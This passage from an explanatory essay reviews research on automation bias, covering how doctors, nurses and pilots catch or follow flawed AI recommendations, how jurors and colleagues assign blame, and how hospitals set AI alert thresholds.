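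*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person abandons a correct first judgement for the machine's wrong one. Festor and colleagues recorded doses before and after doctors saw the AI's suggestion, as this measure requires. But the measure also requires a known correct answer, and nobody knows the ideal dose for a patient with sepsis. The doctors' first prescriptions varied widely even when they had the same information.

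Several features of the experiment made it easier to catch bad advice than it would be at work. The doctors had no time pressure and spent roughly seven minutes on each patient. The researchers had told them that the tool had done well in tests on past records but had not yet been tested on new patients. The doctors also chose their own dose before seeing the machine's, and were then asked outright whether they would stop it. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have raised the rate of stopping. Doctors on a busy ward would probably do worse than 83 percent, though according to *Stuck on Suggestions*, the evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is mixed and the effect may depend on the task.

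Usable eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors gave some idea of how they spotted the bad doses. The doctors looked at the AI screen 37 percent more when the recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at the tool's explanations or go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. They seem to have rejected the dose because it was far from their own. This works well for extreme errors but could miss a moderately wrong dose.

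### Why more overriding is not always safer

The doctors also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. This would matter a great deal in daily use, because most of a working aid's recommendations are presumably safe. If 5 percent of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who stopped safe ones at the same rate as in the experiment would stop about 275 of the 950 safe recommendations.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
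|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Safe | 275 | 675 | 950 |
| All | 317 | 683 | 1,000 |

Only 42 of the 317 stops, or 13 percent, are correct. In the experiment itself, where a third of the recommendations were unsafe, about 63 of 107 stops were correct, or 59 percent. The doctors' judgement is equally good in both cases. If *u* is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, the share of stops that are correct is

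0.83*u* / (0.83*u* + 0.29(1 − *u*))

This reaches one half only when about 26 percent of recommendations are unsafe, and no hospital would knowingly keep an aid that bad.

Suppose the hospital, worried about the 8 unsafe recommendations that got through, urges doctors to be more sceptical, and they then stop 90 percent of the unsafe recommendations and half of the safe ones. Total stops would rise from 317 to 520. Doctors would catch three or four more unsafe recommendations and discard about 200 more safe ones, or roughly 57 for each extra catch.

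Whether patients are safer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In sepsis they might be, since an extreme dose can kill, while a doctor who discards a good recommendation uses their own dose, which may be just as good. But if the aid is valuable because it spots a decline that nobody else has noticed, every good warning a doctor discards could mean late treatment, and risking 57 such delays to catch one bad recommendation would be hard to justify.

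The rates would also change with experience. Doctors who find that only one recommendation in twenty is unsafe will probably come to trust the aid and override fewer recommendations, both safe and unsafe. A lower override rate might therefore mean that doctors had stopped rejecting good advice, or that they had stopped checking the recommendations.

### Nurses who followed the wrong prediction

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods found much less resistance to bad advice in a larger experiment, described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient. They reviewed some cases without AI and others with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency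 care, annotations marking the relevant data, or both.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

A fall of more than 100 percent is possible because the measure is how well the nurses' ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Suppose that without AI the nurses give emergencies an average concern of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. A 100 percent fall would reduce the gap to zero, and a 120 percent fall would make it minus 0.6, meaning that the nurses worried slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

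The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy when they worked alone. When the nurses saw its misleading predictions for those cases, they followed them and got the cases wrong. The annotations hardly helped, even when the data they marked didn't support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. If so, they had no doubts to voice.

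Differences between the two hospital experiments could explain their different results. The doctors in Festor's experiment were practising in intensive care and had committed to a dose before seeing the machine's, while most of the Ohio participants were still students. A wildly wrong dose also looks wrong to anyone who knows the drug, whereas a prediction of 20 percent can seem as plausible as one of 70 percent. The Ohio experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show how much clinical experience protects against bad predictions. It does show that people can fail to use a skill they have demonstrated when a confidently stated prediction contradicts their judgment.

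### Whether a second person catches the error

Hospitals and airlines rarely leave a dangerous decision to one person, so a colleague might catch what the operator misses. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested this idea in the 1990s, well before modern machine learning.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, first describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. These students knew the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

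The aid did not flag 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41 percent of these, while students without it missed 3 percent. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 65 percent of them. Overall, students with the aid still gave more correct responses, 89 in 100 compared with 84, so an organisation that looked only at the average would overlook these errors.

The crew experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for problems while doing two-digit multiplication, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

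Adding a second person made no detectable difference to how many errors operators made. Across all the groups, operators missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. The published account, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), concluded that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make either kind of error.

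A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Following 3.25 of six wrong instructions is a failure rate of 54 percent. If two people each had a 54 percent chance of missing the contradiction, independently of each other, both would miss it 29 percent of the time (0.54 × 0.54). If anyone who noticed spoke up and the pilot listened, pairs would then follow fewer than two of the six wrong instructions.

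Since pairs did no better than individuals, at least one of these conditions must not have been met. Perhaps both students watched the aid and so missed the same things, or the co-pilot was too busy multiplying. The co-pilot may also have noticed and said nothing, or objected and been ignored. Skitka counted button presses, which don't show which of these happened. Earlier research had found that people often make less effort when they share a task, which would explain the result even if nobody kept quiet about a doubt.

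Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

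The pilots knew the right answer and didn't act on it, which is a reason for caution about surveys in which staff say they would question a machine. A parallel study with two-pilot crews also found automation bias, but it didn't compare them with pilots flying alone. Kirwan's 2025 account of newer cockpit simulations covers how quickly pilots recovered after a lightning strike, so it doesn't show whether today's crews catch more of a machine's errors.

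### Teaching people when to doubt

The crew experiment also compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others learned that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error it causes and how to avoid them. This third group followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 for students who learned only that they could check. Students who learned that they must check followed 3.31, which was not reliably better than 3.84. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect.

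None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid did not alert them. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, but without an alert they have to keep watching the gauges unprompted, which Bainbridge had already identified as a task people do badly.

Skitka then tested whether people look at the other evidence and dismiss it, or never look at all. Seventy students imagined a plane that smelled of smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They generally followed whichever was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that students in the flying task had probably followed wrong instructions because they didn't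 check the gauges.

If that is right, people may do better when, at the moment they decide, something shows them how far to trust the machine. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a version of this idea with large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, had 44 doctors diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. After statistical adjustment, these doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. All the doctors had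 completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

In the 2026 trial, 72 doctors who had also trained in AI saw six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained serious errors in three of them. A random half of the doctors also saw a nudge, which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and gave each piece of advice a rating and a traffic light based on the average confidence of three language models.

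According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the models' average confidence in the advice was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 percent, and green at 100 percent. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

Qazi and colleagues found that doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers marking the answers did not know each doctor's group. The true benefit could be trivial, or it could be large enough to offset most of the drop in scores that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and aren't strictly comparable.

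This is one of the few remedies tested in a randomised trial, and a hospital could add it to its software cheaply. But it relies on AI models to flag when doctors should doubt another model's advice. One of the three models that rated the advice was GPT-5.1, which had also written it. Errors planted by researchers may be easier for other models to detect than the mistakes models make naturally, some of which they probably share. A green light on wrong advice could make doctors less likely to question it than no light at all. The doctors also worked through written cases in a 75-minute session, with no colleague or patient present, so the trial can't show whether a red light would help a junior doctor contradict a consultant.

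### Consulting the machine before contradicting a colleague

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, studied this kind of disagreement between colleagues. They filmed 180 intensive care doctors and nurses, in 45 teams of four, during their yearly simulation training at a Swiss teaching hospital. Each team diagnosed and treated a mannequin with a life-threatening condition, such as septic shock or a collapsed lung. The machine was an adaptive ventilator, which automatically adjusts a patient's breathing support. Its screens held readings that could help the team reach a diagnosis, but it didn't suggest one. Everyone had at least six months' experience with it.

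A trained coder sorted 9,850 events into five kinds of team behaviour. Searching through the ventilator's screens counted as consulting the machine, while asking whether the patient's heart had already been slow on arrival counted as consulting a colleague. Speaking up meant voicing a doubt or contradicting what a teammate said or did, as when someone rejected a diagnosis because the ventilator's readings didn't fit it.

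The researchers then used *lag sequential analysis*, which tests whether one behaviour follows another more often than chance would predict. Suppose a recording has 1,000 events, of which 200 are consultations of the machine and 50 are instances of speaking up. Speaking up makes up 5 percent of events, so if the order were random it would come directly after about 10 of the 200 consultations. Suppose it actually does so 20 times. The *z*-value divides the difference between the observed and expected counts by the variation that chance would normally produce, here about 2.8:

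*z* = (20 − 10) / 2.8 ≈ 3.6

Values above 1.96 mean that the sequence is more common than chance would readily explain, and values below −1.96 mean that it is rarer.

Bienefeld and colleagues split the teams at the median score for diagnosis and treatment. In the 22 higher-performing teams, speaking up followed consulting the machine far more often than expected (*z* = 5.09). In the 23 lower-performing teams, there was no reliable link (*z* = 0.87). Speaking up followed consulting a colleague less often than expected in the higher-performing teams (*z* = −2.06), and the result for the lower-performing teams was similar but just short of the usual threshold for significance (*z* = −1.92). New ideas about the diagnosis also tended to follow consulting the machine in the higher-performing teams. In both groups, new ideas were rarer than expected after consulting a colleague.

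The researchers suggest that people find it easier to object when the information comes from a machine, because they can attribute the objection to it and so risk less embarrassment. This fits the theory that people weigh what they stand to lose before speaking. For example, if a nurse says "look at the tidal volumes", the doctor can accept what the screen shows without conceding that the nurse knows better.

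However, higher-performing teams did not speak up significantly more often overall (5.7 times per 20 minutes, against 4.7 in the other teams). So the machine may have changed when people objected without changing how often. Because every team had the ventilator, the experiment can't show whether the same people would have objected less without it, or would have found their evidence somewhere else.

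The study also cannot show that the machine caused the objections. A doctor who already suspects that a colleague is wrong may check the ventilator for proof. Good teams may also both use their equipment well and argue openly, without one causing the other. Splitting the teams at the median makes the result somewhat fragile, since two teams with nearly the same score could land in different groups. The analysis also pooled all the events in each group, so a few argumentative teams could have strongly influenced the result.

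The link with consulting colleagues may be weaker because the analysis counted only the very next coded behaviour. Someone who asks a colleague a question may well ask another before objecting, and then the objection doesn't count as following the first question. The result therefore doesn't show that talking to colleagues keeps people quiet.

All of these objections were aimed at people. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether staff would notice when the ventilator was wrong, so it can't show whether the teams would have challenged the machine. The staff who pointed to the screen to correct a colleague might also have done so when the screen was misleading. Festor's scripted nurse did something similar by arguing for a machine's bad advice, though with little success.

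Bienefeld and colleagues worried that if people "hide behind the technology" to speak up, their own equally valid doubts may get lost, or they may stop trying to overcome their fear of speaking plainly. A nurse who thinks a patient looks wrong, but has no reading to prove it, could then become quieter than before. An experiment could test this by giving some teams an aid that has no data on the crucial symptom and counting how often anyone mentions that symptom.

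### Why reporting stays out of view

Simulation works well for testing whether people notice an error that the researchers already know about. If the researchers also film the team and ask each person afterwards what they were thinking, they can learn whether people tell anyone about the error and what happens next. Most experiments so far have done only one of these things. Festor and colleagues recorded whether doctors disagreed with a dose and whether they would stop it, but the nurse in their simulation followed a script. Bienefeld and colleagues recorded real conversation but did not plant errors in the machine.

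Better measures of teamwork with AI would help. Shaikh and Eppich (2026) write in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* that the standard checklists for judging teamwork in medical simulation were designed for people working with people, and don't measure the quality of decisions to override a machine. An assessor could give a team high marks for clear communication while it agreed to follow a bad recommendation. Shaikh and Eppich also call for studies that follow trainees into real practice, since someone who overrides an AI well in training may not do so at work.

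None of the experiments measured incident reporting. Doctors in Festor's mock ward gave a final answer about the machine and moved on to the next patient, and the unsafe dose needed no report because the researchers had written it. On a real ward, staff decide whether to report later, perhaps at the end of a shift, and their decision depends partly on what came of earlier reports, a history that a one-hour session lacks. The Swiss teams had instructors whose job included making them feel safe, and they discussed the video as a group afterwards, so everyone's mistakes would come up whether or not anyone reported them.

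This is a missed opportunity, because researchers who plant the errors know how many occurred without relying on reports, which is hard to know in real hospitals. They could run shifts over several weeks with an aid that is sometimes wrong, make the hospital's usual reporting form available, and measure the share of errors reported. Some groups could have a manager who answers reports and fixes the problem, and others a manager who never replies. Staff would still know that no patient was at risk and that no real inquiry would follow, so the reporting rate itself would mean little outside the simulation, but the difference between the groups would be more informative.

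## Who is blamed for following or overriding the machine

On a real ward or flight deck, unlike in a simulation, people who overrule a decision aid may later have to justify it to a manager, a court or a patient's family. Expected blame is a large part of what people risk by speaking up. It also makes honest reporting riskier, because a report may show that its author trusted a bad recommendation or dismissed a good one. And it limits human authority, because a pilot who thinks one wrong override could end their career will hesitate to override at all.

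People can also be blamed for following the aid. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Kirwan describes one pilot who ignores an AI's advice and has an accident, and another who follows advice that proves unsafe. Kirwan calls this a *double bind* because it would be easy to blame the human in either case. The table adds the two cases where the operator chooses well.

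| Advice | Operator's choice | What critics can say afterwards | What an honest report would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Follows it | "You should have checked" | An admission of trusting bad advice |
| Right | Overrides it | "The machine told you" | An admission of rejecting good advice |
| Right | Follows it | Nothing | Usually there is nothing to report |
| Wrong | Overrides it | Usually nothing | A near miss that the operator prevented |

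Good overrides are hard to prove. If a doctor rejects an excessive recommended dose and the patient recovers, nobody knows whether the patient would also have recovered on that dose. A bad override is much easier to see, because there is an injured patient and a record of the correct advice. Staff can therefore expect more blame for bad overrides than credit for good ones.

If staff can switch an aid off, they can also be blamed for leaving it off. Kirwan expects people to ask after an accident whether the aid could have prevented it had it been on. Controllers who use an assistant only when they are busy may find that question hard to answer.

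Many doctors expect to be blamed if something goes wrong with AI. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Another thought a psychiatrist who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38 percent of junior doctors held the clinician solely responsible for harm involving AI, another 48 percent held the clinician partly responsible, and none held the developer solely responsible.

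### Just culture when nobody knows how the aid fails

Aviation usually addresses fear of blame through "just culture", which protects decisions that fit a person's experience and training. To apply it, an investigator has to decide what someone with that training could reasonably have done. This is fairly simple for a misread altimeter, because every pilot has learned to read one.

Blame is harder to assign when the decision aid is a neural network, because even its developers may be unable to explain its reasoning. In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Baumgartner and Malakis, both air traffic controllers, imagined a controller who receives a peculiar suggestion from such a system. They pointed out that controllers had no formal training in machine learning or its limitations. They concluded that responsibility shifts to the organisation, since it would be hard to blame controllers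 for decisions that fit the training they had.

On this reading, staff have more protection, at least on paper, if they haven't been trained. Training could therefore leave them better informed but with more reason to fear an inquiry. Once a controller has attended a two-hour course on how the aid fails, an investigator can argue that the controller should have recognised the failure. Baumgartner and Malakis expect these systems to change their behaviour as they receive new data, so the course might also be out of date.

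Kirwan adds that machine learning can fail in so many ways that no course could cover them all, and that investigators may be unable to establish why a system gave its advice. They can usually establish what the pilot did, which probably makes the pilot the easiest to blame. The manufacturer may also argue that regulators had certified the system and that a human was in charge throughout.

Hindsight makes this worse. Kirwan notes that after the first Boeing 737 Max crash, some pilots said publicly that the crew should have known what to do. There was no general agreement that the design had to change until after the second crash. If fellow pilots judged the crew that way, a jury might well do the same.

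In *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle*, Franchina (2023), a professor of transport law, asks whether a controller has a duty to follow an AI's suggestions, and whether a court can use a correct suggestion as evidence against a controller who rejected it. Franchina proposes relaxing the usual legal tests of intent and causation when an AI acts autonomously or can't be understood, and keeping them when a human supervises the AI or its workings are transparent. But many decision aids are both opaque and supervised by a human, so the proposal supports both relaxing and keeping the tests for them.

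Kirwan expects pilots to protect themselves by agreeing with the AI whenever a situation isn't clear-cut, and by leaving things out of their reports. If a pilot writes that they considered the AI's advice but preferred to rely on their own experience, a prosecutor could use that statement against them, so it is safer to describe the decision without mentioning the advice. The airline then never learns why an experienced pilot distrusted the system, information the system's developers would badly need.

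Leaving a disagreement with the AI out of the report helps a radiologist only if no other record shows it. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the patient's images. Radiologists there can't hide that they disagreed, so a written reason may be their best defence.

The argument from aviation is a series of plausible steps with little data to support them. The Just Culture Manifesto, which EUROCONTROL reprinted in HindSight's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), states as a matter of principle that unfair blame reduces trust and reporting. Researchers in medicine have tested one of the steps directly by asking people whom they would blame.

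### What jurors think of a doctor who disagrees

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an online study of a representative sample of US adults, conducted in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that the hospital routinely used recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision; higher ratings meant less liability. After the researchers excluded people who failed comprehension checks and a few others, 1,356 ratings remained.

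Doctors who accepted advice to give the standard dose received the highest average score, 5.77, and those who rejected it received the lowest, 3.87. The second group had both rejected the AI's advice and given an unusual dose, so comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's agreement. Scores were 1.22 points higher when the AI agreed, both for the standard dose (5.77 against 4.55) and for the unusual dose (5.09 against 3.87). Giving the standard dose raised scores by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI agreed. These potential jurors therefore gave the AI's opinion nearly twice as much weight as normal medical practice.

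Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The last two columns of the table were calculated by applying the same subtraction to each group and averaging the two results.

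| Who judged | Followed standard advice | Followed unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice | Rejected standard advice | Value of AI's agreement | Value of standard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

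(The paper gives the physicians' second rating as 60.07, which must be a misprint for 6.07.)

Tacconelli and colleagues say that the American result held up, and the four versions did rank in the same order. But the AI's agreement had only about a third of the effect it had in 2020. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as its use became more common, and these figures suggest the opposite. Public attitudes may have changed, although the second experiment also worded the question differently.

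Overriding a strange recommendation gave doctors no clear protection, even when they did what most colleagues would do. In 2020, doctors who refused the fivefold dose and gave the normal one got lower ratings than those who followed the machine. By 2023, US adults rated the two about equally, as did both German groups.

The penalties are modest, however. Every average in the later experiment was above the middle of the scale, so people generally thought a reasonable doctor could have made any of these decisions. The German physicians were more lenient than either public sample, though there were only about 60 of them for each version. All the ratings come from one cancer scenario, with no lawyers or opposing experts.

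### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*, radiologists who missed a diagnosis were blamed more when they had disagreed with the AI. More than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

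In the brain-bleed case, 56 percent of readers sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found the bleed the radiologist missed. Each of the five versions had at most about 270 readers, so the six-point drop when the AI agreed with the radiologist could easily be chance, but the rise of almost 20 points when it disagreed is much harder to attribute to chance. An AI that agrees with a radiologist may therefore offer little legal protection, while one that disagrees clearly adds to the legal risk.

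When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants what proportion of the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from one half to one third. Bernstein said that error rates also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted the AI, and suggested that people otherwise tend to assume the AI is always right. A hospital that measures its aid's error rate could use the figure to defend its staff and to teach them when to doubt the aid.

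How the radiologist used the AI also affected blame. For a follow-up published in March 2026, the researchers gave 282 mock jurors the same brain-bleed case, in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. This compared with 53 percent if the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

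That 53 percent is close to the 56 percent for a radiologist who used no AI. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but a second look seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said that each practice would have to weigh this legal benefit against the time the extra reading takes.

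Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, said, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who is fairly sure an alert is false can avoid that risk by ordering another scan. The patient then has the anxiety and discomfort of a test the radiologist thought unnecessary. Hospital records would show fewer overrides, which a manager might take as a sign that staff trusted the aid more.

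### When blame discourages a good override

All these experiments begin after a patient has come to harm. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the harm is in the first place. If *f* is the chance of harm from following the advice and *o* the chance from overriding it, the brain-bleed figures imply that overriding is legally safer when

0.75*o* < 0.50*f*

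or when overriding cuts the chance of harm by more than a third.

Suppose that following an aid's advice would harm 60 of 1,000 patients and that every harmed patient sues. A doctor who follows the advice loses 30 cases at the 50 percent rate. If overriding the advice would harm only 48 patients, a doctor who overrides it still loses more cases, 36, at the 75 percent rate. If overriding would harm 32, the doctor loses 24 cases, so overriding is safer for both the patients and the doctor.

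Few harmed patients sue, and mock jurors are only a rough guide to real ones. Still, the calculation suggests that blame is most likely to discourage overrides based on moderate doubt. A doctor who is certain that a dose would be lethal has every reason to refuse it, but one with moderate doubt may be legally safer keeping quiet even when acting on that doubt would be right for the patient.

The incentive could grow if courts begin to treat using AI as part of normal care. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that doctors might then be liable for ignoring it, while remaining responsible if they negligently follow a flawed recommendation. *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a survey in Wales, found that patients and clinicians wanted clinicians to be free to reject AI recommendations, but there was also concern that they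 would do so without good reason.

### Colleagues and the public judge differently

Doctors who rely on AI may lose the respect of their colleagues, even when it helps them with a jury. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a doctor described as prescribing a new diabetes drug. On a scale of 1 to 7, ratings of the doctor's clinical skill averaged 5.93 when the description didn't mention AI, 4.99 when the doctor used generative AI only to verify a decision, and 3.79 when it was the main tool for the decision. Ratings of competence followed the same pattern.

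Nothing went wrong in these stories, and nobody disagreed with the AI. The clinicians rated the doctor lower for needing it, even though on average they rated such tools as somewhat useful. The researchers had invited about 4,000 people, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. But a drop of more than two points is large, and it gives doctors a reason to hide their use of AI. A doctor who hides it can't report the AI's mistakes without revealing that they used it.

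The public also thinks less of doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 US adults rated a doctor's competence at 3.85 on average when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.66 when the doctor used it for diagnosis, and 3.71 when the doctor used it for administration.

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), by Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues, examines how people blame hospitals when a patient is harmed. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, people held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to consider legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was.

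A second study compared three ways for doctors and AI to work together. In the first, the AI did the main task under limited oversight. In the second, a doctor reviewed or built on the AI's output. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's. People held the hospital significantly less responsible under the third arrangement and said they were less likely to complain.

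A hospital could respond by giving doctors more time to examine each case, or just by advertising that a doctor is always involved. Advertising is cheaper and could leave the doctor in Elish's moral crumple zone, blamed for the system's mistakes. The studies measured reactions to the hospital, so a shift of blame from the hospital to the doctor would look like an improvement.

### Whether to follow, override or write it down

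Judging by these experiments, a doctor who cares only about avoiding blame does best to follow AI advice that matches normal practice, but the best choice is unclear when the advice is unusual. Colleagues, jurors and the public all seem to prefer a doctor who forms an independent opinion and uses the AI as a check. This is also a sensible way to catch errors, since doctors in Festor's mock ward round chose a dose before seeing the machine's and rejected most of its unsafe recommendations.

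The evidence on documenting a disagreement is weaker. Kirwan fears that evidence of having considered and rejected the AI's advice would hurt a professional in court. The jurors' leniency towards radiologists who read the scan twice counts somewhat against this, because the jurors knew that the radiologist had seen the AI's warning and still disagreed. But they also knew that the radiologist had looked again. Writing "I re-examined the scan and found no bleeding" shows care, while "I preferred to rely on my own experience" could sound arrogant. Researchers could give mock jurors the same case with each note, or with none, and see which does the most damage.

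### Whether blame changes what people report

Researchers do not yet know whether blame for AI-related errors makes staff report fewer of them. The experiments measured how observers judge a doctor, but none tracked what doctors reported afterwards.

Surveys that don't involve AI suggest that fear of blame affects whether staff report errors. Bany Hamdan, Javison and Alharbi (2023), in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, surveyed 211 staff at a Saudi hospital. The main barriers to reporting were wanting to avoid trouble (60 percent) and worry about legal action (59 percent). *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, includes a survey of 251 nurses in Iran. About half had experienced an error, and 71 percent had not reported it. Their worries included blame, demotion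 and financial penalties.

Fear isn't always the main reason people give for staying silent, as federal inspectors found in US hospitals. Where it isn't, promising not to punish people would do little to get them to speak up.

One experiment came close to varying expected blame directly. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* compared radiologists' decisions when the AI's results would be kept in the patient's file and when they would be deleted. This can change how exposed a person feels without changing the medical evidence. However, the radiologists knew that no lawsuit could result, and the experiment measured whether they recommended follow-up. A similar experiment could give staff a reporting form and tell only some of them that lawyers might obtain it.

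*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* asked nurses about psychological safety, which it defined as feeling able to use, question, override or report concerns about an AI's triage advice without fear of blame. But the study used their answers to predict whether they intended to use the system, so a nurse who felt safe enough to reject the AI constantly would have counted as a poor result.

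For *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026) surveyed 109 clinicians, managers, lawyers and technical staff in one Romanian hospital network. They asked how able people felt to explain, document and report an AI-related error, which is the closest available proxy for willingness to report. Nurses averaged 2.8 out of 5, the lowest of any group, while legal and compliance staff averaged 3.8. Nurses also scored lowest on access to reporting channels and templates, although they are often closest to the patient when an aid goes wrong.

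People more inclined to change their practice for legal protection felt less able to report, as expected from the blame argument, but the correlation was only −0.27. Knowledge of the legal rules was more strongly linked to confidence in reporting, at 0.49, or 0.41 after adjusting for people's jobs. Some staff may stay silent because they don't know what the rules require, which is easier to fix than a fear of being sued. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't show whether knowledge produces confidence. People who feel able to file a report may also still choose not to.

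The 43 respondents who had seen an AI error or near miss felt more confident about reporting one than the other respondents did (an average of 3.4 against 2.9), but they were also more defensive (3.6 against 3.2). Seeing an aid fail may teach staff how to report an error and also make them more aware of what they could lose by reporting it.

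## Field studies of AI alerts and recommendations in hospitals

Unlike mock jurors, who judge a single story about an aid, hospital staff use the same aid every day, under rules about who sees its output and what they must do next. Field studies can record how those rules affect who speaks to whom, but they are less good at establishing who was right, because researchers don't plant errors on a real ward.

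### How an alert travels

An alert starts with a model that gives each patient a score. The hospital sets the score that triggers an alert, chooses who receives it, writes the protocol they must follow, and decides who may call off the response. These management decisions affect staff authority more than the model's prediction does.

The threshold for an AI alert depends partly on staffing. In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis in emergency patients. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that the team aimed for at most four high-risk alerts an hour, the most that suited a single nurse. With two nurses, the hospital could have set a lower threshold and received alerts about more patients from the same model.

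Stanford Hospital alerts staff when a patient's deterioration score reaches 65 out of 100. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) reports that precision and recall were both 20 percent at that threshold. So for every 100 patients who went on to need urgent care, the alert would identify 20 in advance and miss 80, whom nurses would have to notice themselves. It would also raise 80 false alarms.

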